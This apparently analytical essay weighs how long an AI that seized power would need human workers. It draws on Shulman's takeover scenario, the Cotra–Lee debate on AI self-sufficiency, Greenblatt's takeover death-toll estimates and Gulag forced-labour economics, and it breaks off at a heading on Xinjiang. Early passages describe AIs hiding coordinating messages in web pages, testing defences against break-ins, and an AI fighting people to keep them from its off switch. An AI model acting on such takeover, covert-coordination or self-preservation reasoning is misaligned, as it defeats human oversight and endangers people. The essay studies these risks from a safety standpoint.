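Patel asked whether the AIs' dependence on worldwide supply chains would make them easy to stop. Shulman thought this dependence would help humans only a little if the AIs kept their plans secret, since people would go on building what the AIs needed. It would help more if the AIs revealed themselves early. In his example, an 80-terabyte model would need at least 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. The AIs could fit some of their skills into smaller models, but they would lose others. Shulman thinks the supply chain matters mainly because governments can use it to regulate AI before a takeover attempt begins.

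Shulman does not discuss how supply chains also affect his claim about rebellion. Phones are useless as sensors without masts, cables and power stations, which people maintain. If enough technicians stopped work, phone surveillance would fail across large areas, and killing the technicians would not restore it. The AIs could still threaten them or their families, and some would give in. But rebellion would remain possible until the AIs could run the network themselves, which would make them close to what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient.

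Another hope is that the AIs would fight each other, and Shulman agrees that badly coordinated factions could destroy one another. He also thinks AIs might fear destruction less than people do, because training constantly creates and deletes copies, and a system that came through it would probably not care much about any single copy. AIs could coordinate by hiding messages in web pages or scientific papers, which people would read without noticing the messages.

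This shows only that the AIs could talk to each other, and they might still fail to agree. An AI that does not mind losing a copy of itself may still care a lot whether its own goals or a rival's win. Shulman's scenario needs every AI that could expose the plot to keep quiet, and he gives good reasons to think that would be hard. Training pushes a system towards whatever its human judges rate most highly, and they would give the highest ratings to evidence of a conspiracy. If asked, the plotters would even have to write convincing plans for putting down a robot rebellion.

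Shulman also suggests that developers test their defences by training an AI to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. If the banana appears, the developers know that their defences have failed, even if they cannot tell how. Tests like this are part of the reason he thinks a takeover is less likely than not. They work only while a failure is harmless, and nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

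### Human rulers with the same tools

Shulman remarks in passing that human authorities could misuse the same means of control. They would need much less luck than his AIs, because a government already has territory, police and some legal power over phone companies. It can skip the hacking, the pandemic and the secret bargains. It does need AI systems that obey it, but most developers are trying to build obedient systems.

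The Dwarkesh Podcast essay treats this as the greater danger. It appeared after the US Department of War declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The essay praises the refusal but argues that refusals are unlikely to hold for long. It predicts that by 2028 a government will be able to use freely available models good enough to describe what a camera sees, even if the leading companies object. Citizens would then have to rely on the law and on the expectation that their government does not carry out mass surveillance.

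A government would not need a lethal device either. Schneier on Security describes systems that would work like speed cameras for any rule, identifying offenders and fining them on the spot. At an error rate of one in a million, such a system would wrongly fine about 340 people a day in a country with the population of the United States. Most would complain but pay, so the government could run the system for years with mistakes that would wreck Shulman's version within months.

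## How long AI rulers would need human workers, and what would follow

A strike by network technicians could blind Shulman's AIs only until machines can do the technicians' work. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has tried to forecast when that will happen. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

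The definition covers machinery as well as software. Cotra explains that to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power stations, chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. If a material ran short, they would have to find another.

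AIs that could run a power station with robots would still fail the test if people still ran it, because the electricity might stop before the AIs could build the robots they needed. Cotra counts this requirement as a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to hand their own work to AI within a couple of years of it being able to do it, and she considers doubt about this an important disagreement.

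Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI might become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

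### Hands, brains and repairs

Both accept that humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would quickly make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. A robot can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires the right amount of force, and human hands are full of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, which leaves little data to train a robot on. She also gave the usual reply, that self-driving cars see less well than people but make up for it with radar and lasers, and a robot hand might make up for poor touch in a similar way.

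Remote control offers a rough check on Lee's claim, because it puts a person in charge of a robot's body. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) describes warehouse work by the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, usually operated by a person. With its arms bent, the G1 can carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes, and then needs 5 to 10 minutes to cool down. Better control software would not change that, so Lee is right about this robot at least. But in 2024 the first G1s managed only two or three minutes with half the load, and then needed about half an hour to recover.

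Lee worries even more about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is useless. He once visited Starship, whose delivery robots drive along pavements at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no new invention. He makes a similar point about Waymo's driverless cars. Ten years ago their software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

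A robot that performs 1,000 actions in a shift will fail about ten times per shift if each action succeeds 99% of the time, and about once every ten shifts if the rate is 99.99%. An AI ruler would need people to deal with these failures until robots could do it for each other.

Lee also expects most automation to use machines other than humanoid robots. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher, and can do nearly all of a job if a person brings it the parts. If the number of humanoids rose rapidly, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. Cotra suggests that very capable AIs might skip robots and develop microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

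### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings one particular machine needs. Other industries also depend on this kind of knowledge. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report on humanoids in factories, gives the example of chemical plants, where experienced workers can tell what is happening inside a machine from its noise or vibration.

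Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, above all at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that AI developers depend on and that cannot keep up with their orders. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee is not sure that factory staff are what limits chip production, so he doubts that automating their work would be so profitable.

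His thought experiment also makes things harder for the AIs than a takeover would, because it removes all the experts at once. An AI ruler that kept them at work could record everything they did. If it directed them through cameras and earpieces, every repair would produce training data for the robots meant to replace them. Recordings would help less with jobs that depend on touch, for the reason Brooks gives.

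### A thousand people or tens of millions

Cotra also asked Lee about an easier milestone, an AI population that needs only about a thousand unskilled people to do what its robots cannot. Lee agreed that this kind of society could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people would not put up with it. But he thought it would need tens of millions of people, because human workers climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to join cables, cut timber and work in mines. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but a person would still have to be on site to do the rest, for example at a mine in Chile that produces something the AI needs.

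Cotra had in mind thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and would like someone to count them properly and track the number as it falls. Nobody has done so, and the two forecasts for the years in between are based on intuition.

The number of workers needed affects what kind of rule is possible. An AI could bribe, deceive or threaten a thousand people one by one, perhaps without anyone else noticing. Tens of millions would need food, transport and policing, so an AI that depended on them would have to run something like a state or control an existing one. Lee's examples resemble the work that Warwick gave his labourers, on rough ground and in awkward spaces, but they suit labour camps poorly. A camp gathers workers in one place, which works for mining but not for cable repair, because repairers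 have to go wherever the cable breaks.

### The robots of 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (reported in Fortune, 2026). They shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to another firm, Counterpoint Research, cited in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Few of these robots do a factory worker's job. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

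The average price of a humanoid robot was about $30,000. A1.ro's *Roboții umanoizi se vând deja online* reports that makers took in over $740 million in the same six months and that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 robots, which gives that average. Unitree charges $27,300 before tax for the G1, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that its parts cost $8,976, so prices could fall.

The robots are slow. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, another Chinese maker, admits its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. The company's target for 2027 is 80%. 潮新闻 watched a garment-factory robot take ten seconds to lay a piece of cloth on a table, and the robot's maker put its efficiency at 20 to 30% of a person's. In one of the longest trials on record, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid from the American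 company Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Those are Figure's own numbers, though Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) notes that BMW has not disputed them.

Tesla began producing its Optimus robot in October 2026 but does not expect to deliver any to customers until late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the obstacles, so both sides of the debate can cite them as evidence.

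### When a person is cheaper than a robot

A ruler that cared only about cost would compare the price of the same work from a person and from a robot. Each hour of a captive's work costs s + g. The subsistence cost, s, keeps the worker alive and able to work, and the control cost, g, pays for guards and surveillance. Let q be the person's hourly output divided by the robot's, and r the robot's hourly cost. People are worth using while

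(s + g) / q < r.

Take a $30,000 robot that lasts 10,000 working hours and needs $1 an hour for energy and repairs. Its hourly cost is

r = 30,000 / 10,000 + 1 = $4.

If a person does four times as much work as the robot, the ruler can spend up to $16 an hour on that person before the robot becomes cheaper. If they do the same amount of work, the limit is $4. For a paid worker, the wage replaces s + g.

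The assumption that a person does four times the robot's work is realistic for now. By UBTech's figures, q is between 2 and about 3.3, and by the garment robot's, it is between about 3.3 and 5. The robot's working life is much less certain, and it matters a great deal.

| Robot's working life | Robot's cost per hour | Most a person can cost at four times the output | Most a person can cost at equal output |
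|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | $31 | $124 | $31 |
| 10,000 hours | $4 | $16 | $4 |
| 30,000 hours | $2 | $8 | $2 |

The BMW trial covered 1,250 hours. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume that a G1 robot lasts two years and calculate that it can now move boxes for less than the $30 an hour a human worker costs. But they also assume that a person controls the robot the whole time, so the job still needs a human worker, who can do it remotely.

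People can be very cheap to keep. The 1.3 kilograms of wheat that would feed one of Warwick's labourers for a day costs well under a dollar at wholesale prices, and a ruler that took over the world would not have to pay to raise the people who were already adults. Suppose that food, shelter and medicine cost $1 for each hour worked. Even if a robot could match human output for $4 an hour, the ruler would save money by using people as long as guarding them cost less than $3 an hour.

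Cheaper robots alone would therefore take a long time to make people useless, but robots that work much faster would do it sooner. If a robot did ten times as much as a person, q would be 0.1 and the limit would fall to 40 cents an hour, which is less than the worker's keep. Ajeya Cotra has described a stage well past self-sufficiency at which people would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. At that stage q would be zero or negative because people would only get in the way, so no worker would be cheap enough to be worth keeping.

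### Why not build the robots first?

AIs may become capable enough to subjugate humanity years before there are enough machines to replace human workers. This is the usual reply to the common objection that such AIs could build robots instead of enslaving people. Shulman's AIs need knowledge and a modest laboratory to threaten governments with a disease, but even excellent planners would need mines, factories and time to replace tens of millions of workers. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

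Suppose an AI needed 50 million robots to replace its human workers, and the world made 50,000 in the first year. If output doubled every year, the AI would have enough robots after ten years. If output quadrupled every year, roughly as it has done lately, it would have enough after six. If each robot did only a quarter of a person's work, the AI would need 200 million, which would take twelve years if output doubled annually or seven if it quadrupled.

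These figures assume that no robot ever wears out, so Lee's concern about repairs also applies to how many robots could be kept in service. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains* reports that Elon Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week, a rate he expects to reach in "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer". That is about a million a year. If each robot lasted two years, the factory could keep at most about two million in service, and a fleet of 50 million would need 25 million replacements a year.

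An AI ruler could build robots faster than the market would. The world's factories make around 90 million motor vehicles a year, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) notes that Tesla's robot line occupies space where the company used to make electric cars. An AI that controlled the car industry could convert much of it to robot production within a few years if it had a robot worth copying, but people would have to do most of the conversion. The reply to the objection therefore holds for some years, and Lee's estimate of a decade or more looks long for a ruler that could use every car plant to make robots.

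### When the work runs out

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if AI took over, the expected death toll would be about half of the people alive at the time, and human extinction would be around 25% likely. The death toll is an average over outcomes that range from nobody surviving to almost everybody surviving. Greenblatt warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also counts some fates other than death as death, such as rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they approve of whatever the AI does.

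The largest danger in his account is industrial growth. AIs with all the power would keep building, and could end up boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials, unless they had some reason to keep people alive. A very weak reason might do. Greenblatt thinks that sparing people would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and would cost them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive, either because they cared a little or because somebody else, perhaps aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, for example because rival AIs are racing each other and none can afford the delay. So the chance that people survive the expansion through a slight motive is

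0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that have no wish to grow quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

Two other causes add to the total. AIs may kill people in order to win or to stay in power. If expansion does not wipe out humanity, Greenblatt expects this to kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. AIs may also want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition for its own sake, to which he gives an 8% chance of many deaths and 4% of extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. In the remaining three quarters of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, and

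0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Human labour plays little part in Greenblatt's reasons why AIs might spare people. He mentions that AIs might do so to keep human allies during a transition. After that, people would survive because keeping them alive would take few resources, whether or not they were useful. He also considers an AI that moves people into shelters while it destroys the environment outside. The shelters would confine people, as Warwick's camps would, but nobody inside would have a job.

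The need for workers matters more during the takeover itself. Greenblatt argues that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because the survivors would be more of a threat to them. But weaker AIs are also more likely to need human labour, and a pandemic used against people would also kill the engineers who run power stations. Once robots could do the work, such an AI would lose this reason to keep people alive, though people could still threaten it.

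A commenter on Redwood Research's post followed the reasoning but gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover, and that a half-successful attempt might produce an AI satisfied with crude simulations of people praising it. If the figure is 15% instead of 85%, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from 68% to 12%, and most of humanity would probably die. Nobody can measure the motives of an AI that does not exist yet, so Greenblatt's estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. He thinks the disagreement should change few decisions, since a takeover would be a disaster either way.

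Other critics doubt that an AI that cared a little about humans would give up even a little for them. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. An AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet still choose the galaxy over the people. Defenders answer that restraint often doesn't depend on how much there is to gain. Few people would kill their neighbours for more land, however much was on offer. Only evidence about real AI systems can show whether training gives them that kind of restraint.

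### Whether an AI would rather settle

Greenblatt's definition of takeover leaves out cases in which AIs gain power through deals with people and largely keep those deals. Some supporters of faster AI development think a misaligned AI would prefer such a deal to a war. War destroys things both sides want, so some way of dividing them would normally leave both sides better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength, be unable to trust each other's promises, or want something they cannot divide.

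Suppose that everything the two sides want is worth 100, that the AI is certain to win a war against people, and that it would lose 3 by fighting. It would end up with 97, so it should accept any deal that leaves it at least that much. People would lose everything in the war, so they should accept almost any deal. Any deal that gives people between 0 and 3 is therefore better for both sides than war, but people can never get more than the 3 the AI would lose by fighting.

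A share of 3 out of 100 may not be enough for humanity to live on. Farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land, so if the 100 were the Earth's resources, 3 would feed only a small part of humanity. A settlement could therefore be rational for both sides and still leave most people to starve. Once the AI had spread into space, supporting everyone would take only a tiny share of its resources, but people would have to survive until then.

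Fearon's reasons for war do not all apply equally. An AI would probably know people's strength well, but people might not believe the AI's strength until they saw it, and a demonstration could do great harm or show them how to defend themselves. The two sides could easily divide land and energy but not control of an off switch, because people either can shut the AI down or can't. An AI that wanted to survive might fight over that alone.

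Trust is the hardest problem, and the AI's need for workers makes it harder. While people run the power stations, the AI would lose far more than 3 in a war. If it could lose 60 in a general strike, people could demand up to 60. Each new robot lowers that figure, and a self-sufficient AI would lose only what the fighting destroyed. People would therefore get the best terms early, but the AI could later break its promises while losing little. People might build a device that destroyed something valuable if the AI broke its word, but the AI would have years to find a way round it. Other AIs might refuse to deal with one that cheated, if they were independent of it and could see what it had done.

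People could also refuse to build the robots. But if one country refused, its rivals would accept the AI's offer, as in Shulman's scenario, and the AI would need only enough countries to build the robots.

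## What the Soviet Gulag shows about forced labour

A ruler that still needs human workers can pay them or force them to work. The Soviet Union did both for about 25 years, often on the same building site. Historians have been able to compare the results since its archives opened in the 1990s. The Gulag, a Russian acronym for the Main Administration of Camps, ran the labour camps for the interior ministry. Much of the archival research on its economics appeared in *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), a collection edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev.

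### Prisoners first, work second

In June 1929 the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, ordered new camps in remote regions to extract natural resources. Officials planned for up to 50,000 prisoners. According to Khlevnyuk's *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, the camps held almost 180,000 by January 1930 because the government had begun forcing peasants on to collective farms and arresting those it saw as enemies. The number of prisoners rose from 1.2 million to nearly 1.7 million during the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, and peaked at about 2.5 million in the early 1950s.

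Demand for labour does not explain this growth. Gregory notes in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* that the Gulag's planners kept expecting fewer prisoners, even in a five-year plan they drew up during the Great Terror. They then had to find work for whoever arrived. Alexopoulos (2017) points out in *Amnesty 1945* that most inmates were ordinary criminal offenders and that most eventually left.

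About two thirds of the Gulag's economic activity was construction. Prisoners made up about 2% of the Soviet labour force but about 20% of its construction workers. They dug canals, laid railways, cut timber and mined nearly all of the country's gold.

The death rate depended heavily on the war and on the camp. In 1942 and 1943 a quarter of all camp prisoners died each year, and the ministry recorded 1,005,000 deaths in camps and colonies from 1941 to 1945. At Norilsk, a mining and smelting complex north of the Arctic Circle, the death rate averaged 5.5% in those two years. Norilsk supplied nickel for weapons, so it received healthier prisoners and fed them somewhat better.

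### Rations, targets and faked work

*Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, describes how managers at the Norilsk camp, which held 92,000 prisoners at its peak, tried to get work out of them. Prisoners had the same output targets as free workers in the same industry elsewhere. Those who missed the target usually got less food, and those who beat it got more. In 1937 the managers moved 400 grams of bread from the basic ration to "bonus bread", which prisoners had to earn. They often rewarded or penalised a whole brigade, so one slow worker could mean less food for the others, which gave them a reason to push him.

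Cutting prisoners' rations for missing work targets could easily backfire. A labourer who needs 5 kWh of food a day uses about 1.9 kWh of it to stay alive. If the camp cuts the ration by a fifth, to 4 kWh, the energy left for work falls by about a third, from 3.1 to 2.1 kWh. The prisoner will then miss the next target by more and lose more food. Managers at Norilsk had to use this punishment cautiously, because hungry prisoners caught dysentery and tuberculosis and stopped working altogether.

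Prisoners also defended themselves by faking work, which they called *tufta*. A brigade might report more than it had done, and its bosses had little reason to check, because they had targets of their own. Khlevnyuk found that faked work often saved prisoners' lives. It also makes the Gulag's production figures unreliable, and probably too high.

### How productive the prisoners were

According to the blog Window on Eurasia (2019), the historian Leonid Borodkin estimated that prisoners were at best less than half as productive as other Soviet workers, and that their output cost at least five times as much as free workers' output once guards and other controls were counted.

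The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the first. If a prisoner produces half as much as a free worker at five times the cost per unit, the state must spend 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times a free worker's wage on each prisoner. Tikhonov reports in *The End of the Gulag* that prisoners cost the state budget 8 billion rubles a year in the early 1950s. That is about 270 rubles a month for each of 2.5 million prisoners, while workers in the clothing and shoe industries, among the lowest paid, earned about 650. Camps also paid some of their costs from their own output, so the full cost was higher, but probably not high enough to make the fivefold figure typical.

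The comparison also mixes the effects of force with the effects of the job. Prisoners did most of the heavy construction in the worst climates, often with hand tools, and free workers would have produced less there too. But even Norilsk, with its healthier workers and better food, relied increasingly on rewards.

The Gulag used more guards per prisoner as it grew. In 1941 it had 107,000 guards for 1.9 million prisoners, or one for every 18, according to Gregory. By 1953 it had 257,000 for 2.5 million, or about one for every ten. Many of the guards were prisoners themselves, so guarding would have cost less than employing that many free guards.

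Guarding prisoners also got in the way of their work. A prisoner who moved from site to site was more useful but harder to watch. Since guards were scarce, camp directors let many prisoners move around outside the camp unescorted, sometimes without Moscow's permission.

### Early release and wages

The most effective reward was a shorter sentence. Under the "work credit" system of the 1930s, prisoners who beat their targets went home early. Lavrenty Beria, the interior minister, abolished it in 1939 because the best workers were leaving after half or a third of their terms. Khlevnyuk writes that the change kept more workers in the camps but took away their main incentive to work.

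By the late 1940s officials wanted to bring back sentence credits. Norilsk introduced them in 1950, and a miner who beat the monthly target by at least 21% could earn three days' credit towards his sentence for each day's work. The camp's director began using this generous scale before he had legal approval. The credits cost the camp no money, but its best workers left first because they earned credits fastest.

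Norilsk had also paid cash bonuses since the 1930s, but they were small, about two rubles per prisoner per day in the 1940s. An engineer named Gayevsky received 100 rubles and the right to eat engineers' meals for proposing an improvement that saved 185,100 rubles. Borodkin and Ertz think the meals mattered more to him than the money. In 1950 the government introduced regular wages, and in 1952 the average Norilsk prisoner received about 225 rubles a month in cash, roughly 15% of what a civilian earned in a similar job. An inspection that year found that wages had been a major incentive for most prisoners to produce more.

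In January 1951 the ministry also asked to release 6,000 prisoners early and hire them to build two hydroelectric stations, where too few people could operate machinery. Machines did 52% of the ministry's earth-moving in 1946 and 88% in 1952. It is much harder for a guard to tell whether an excavator driver is looking after the engine than whether a man with a shovel is digging.

In 1950 Norilsk had 25,000 of these "free" workers, but about 20,000 were former prisoners, exiles or people the state had forcibly resettled. Many could not leave the city, and former prisoners did not get the extra Arctic pay that newcomers received. Managers could therefore pay them less than it would have cost to attract workers from elsewhere.

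### When force pays

The economist Evsey Domar explained in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) why employers might want to restrict workers in this way. Suppose land is free and a family can grow ten sacks of grain on it. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than ten sacks, but a hired family grows only ten sacks on similar land, so the landowner has nothing left. If the state forbids the family to leave, the landowner can take five of the ten sacks. Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together. His main example was Russia, where the state tied peasants to estates in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as it gained huge areas of new farmland.

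The Gulag's remote camps partly fit this account. Workers were scarce in the Arctic, and free workers were expensive. Newcomers who signed a three-year contract at Norilsk in the late 1940s got double pay, and a six-month paid holiday after two and a half years. But Domar knew that scarcity was not enough to produce serfdom. Serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of the people there.

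Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) offers an explanation for why a shortage of workers can either weaken or strengthen forced labour. In their model, an employer can spend money on pay or on force, and force lets the employer demand more effort for less pay. When labour is scarce, what each worker produces is worth more, which makes force more attractive. But workers also have better alternatives, such as a job in a nearby town, which makes them more expensive to hold. Serfdom can therefore decline where peasants have somewhere else to go and grow harsher where they do not.

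An AI ruler that still needed human manual labour would face the same two effects. Shulman expects manual work to become much more valuable in an economy full of AI, which would increase the gain from seizing it. Whether workers had alternatives would depend on how much of the world the AI controlled. If there were rival employers beyond its reach, it would have to guard its workers or outbid the rivals. If it controlled all the land and food, people would have to accept whatever low wages it offered. It would then have no need for serfs, because there would be no free land in Domar's sense.

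How well forced labour works also depends on the type of work. Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that threats of pain can drive people to great physical effort but make them anxious and resentful. An employer can tolerate this in ditch-digging. Rewards are more effective for work that needs care, because frightened people make mistakes and angry ones can do expensive damage without getting caught. The Gulag's administrators seem to have learned this. They kept scientists and engineers in special research institutes, with much better living conditions than loggers had.

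The jobs that Cotra and Lee expect to be hardest for robots, such as repairs, mostly require care. If an AI used pain to make people repair its power stations, they could do the repairs badly.

### A comparison with numbers

An hour of forced labour costs s + g, the worker's keep plus the guarding. Let e be the prisoner's output as a share of a free worker's. Forced labour is cheaper than a wage of w when

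(s + g) / e < w.

Set s at 1, g at 0.5, e at 0.5 and w at 2.5. These numbers are only illustrative, although a guarding cost of 0.5 would fit the Gulag's one guard for every ten prisoners if a guard cost five times as much as a prisoner's keep. Each unit of forced output then costs

(1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 3,

so the ruler does better to pay 2.5. If automation cuts the guarding cost to 0.1, the cost falls to

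(1 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 2.2,

and forced labour becomes cheaper. The two options break even at a guarding cost of 0.25, so automation would only have to halve the original cost.

| Arrangement | Cost per hour | Output per hour | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker with other job offers | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Prisoner with human guards | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Prisoner with automated guarding | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
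| Prisoner with human guards and a bonus of 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| Prisoner with automated guarding, doing careful work | 1.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Paid worker with no other employer | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The bonus shows why officials paid prisoners as well as threatening them. Paying the prisoner an extra 0.3 raises the hourly cost by a fifth, but if output rises from 0.5 to 0.8, each unit costs a quarter less. Better surveillance could also raise output by exposing faked work. With human guards, an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 would bring the cost per unit down to the free wage of 2.5.

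Automated guarding does not always make forced labour cheaper than free labour. If fear and resentment reduce a prisoner's output in careful work to 0.2, each unit costs 5.5, more than twice the free wage. Even if guarding cost nothing, each unit would still cost 1 / 0.2 = 5.

The last row of the table matters most for an AI that rules everywhere. In ordinary work, a prisoner at half output costs at least 1 / 0.5 = 2 per unit of output, even if guarding costs nothing. A ruler that can get free workers to accept any wage below 2 therefore saves nothing by building camps. Starvation wages might reduce the workers' effort, but that would justify camps only if prisoners worked harder than hungry employees.

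Cheap automated guarding is therefore most dangerous when used by a ruler that controls some people completely but has to compete for others. A government with a closed border and a growing economy is in roughly that position.

The calculation also leaves out deaths. *Life in the Gulag* compares the camps with slavery in the American South, where owners lost money when a slave died. Some states compensated owners whose slaves they executed. A Gulag director did not own his prisoners, and the police could send more to replace those who died. An AI that depended on a limited number of skilled people would be more like the slave owner.

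### Camps that made no economic sense

By the late 1940s many officials believed that the camps cost more than they produced, a view Tikhonov found throughout the Gulag's archives. In 1951 the deputy interior minister proposed sending 1.8 million prisoners into exile, where they would work for wages without guards. The head of the Gulag objected that such a large change would seriously damage the economy, and the ministry rejected the plan.

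Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within three weeks the government announced an amnesty. It covered people with sentences of up to five years, as well as groups such as pregnant women and the incurably ill, as von Geldern explains in *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*. Khlevnyuk puts the releases at about 1 million, while Tikhonov counts 1.5 million in three months, about 60% of all prisoners. Tikhonov also shows that those released had committed much the same crimes as the people on the 1951 list. Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that more than a million prisoners remained and that many revolted. After 1956 the interior ministry itself proposed ending forced labour.

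The new leaders also cancelled building projects worth 49 billion rubles, nearly half of the ministry's programme. Many of the Gulag's projects had been of little use. The White Sea–Baltic Canal ran at 44% of capacity in 1940 and 20% in 1950. In the Arctic, prisoners spent years building a railway that cost 3.3 billion rubles and was never finished. Khlevnyuk argues that cheap, mobile labour encouraged this waste, because leaders could start a project without asking whether anyone needed it.

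The camps did so badly as businesses that Stalin must have valued them for something else. They isolated people he considered dangerous, punished them, and frightened those still outside. The strongest evidence that politics came first is the Great Terror, when the state executed almost 700,000 people in 16 months, including many skilled workers and specialists of the kind the camps lacked.

Ertz (2007) argues in *Forced Labour in Noril'sk* that the camps treated prisoners mainly as an economic resource, and that production tended to take priority over isolation and punishment. This is compatible with Khlevnyuk's evidence if the number of arrests depended on politics but what happened to prisoners afterwards depended on economics. A camp director with a nickel target had good reason to care about output even if Stalin had sent him the prisoners for political reasons.

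Terror could also have had economic value, because the threat of the camps disciplined people who were never sent there. If a workforce of 100 includes two prisoners who each produce half as much as a free worker, the two together produce as much as one free worker. If fear makes the other 98 work 1% harder, the state gains almost as much again. But Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, argue that coercion also made labour and capital more likely to go to the wrong places, and that the economy did better after Stalin's successors reduced coercion.

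### Which of these motives an AI would share

A human dictator has rivals who could replace him, and he may want revenge on them. He may also believe that whole classes of people deserve punishment, or want a canal named after him. An AI could pursue its goals, including gaining power or resources, without any of these motives. It might still pick some of them up, since developers train AI systems on human writing, which contains many accounts of revenge.

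Isolating and deterring opponents is useful to almost any ruler that people can still harm. An AI that depended on human technicians might imprison some to deter the rest from sabotaging its power stations. It would not need camps for that if it could track people through their phones and cut off their food or money.

People might also end up in forced labour because the ruler had already locked them up for another reason. Suppose the ruler pays 1 for a prisoner's food and shelter and 0.5 for guarding, whether or not the prisoner works. If work adds 0.4 to the cost of food and the prisoner produces half as much as a free worker, each unit costs the ruler only

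0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

extra, compared with 2.5 for a free worker. Stalin's interior ministry was in this position when it found itself with far more prisoners than it had planned for. An AI that confined people to keep them out of its way could be in the same position. It would then have a reason to make them work, even though their work would never have justified building the camp.

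## Xinjiang, where a human government combined camps with automated policing

In 2017 the Chinese government began locking people up on a large scale in Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people in China's far northwest. Like Stalin's interior ministry, it locked people up for political reasons and then found work for many of them. It used software to help choose whom to lock up. Nearly half of the region's people are Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim and speak a Turkic language. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi, the regional capital, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, the country's majority. From 2013 attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. The government describes its policies in Xinjiang since then as counter-terrorism.

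### How the police platform works

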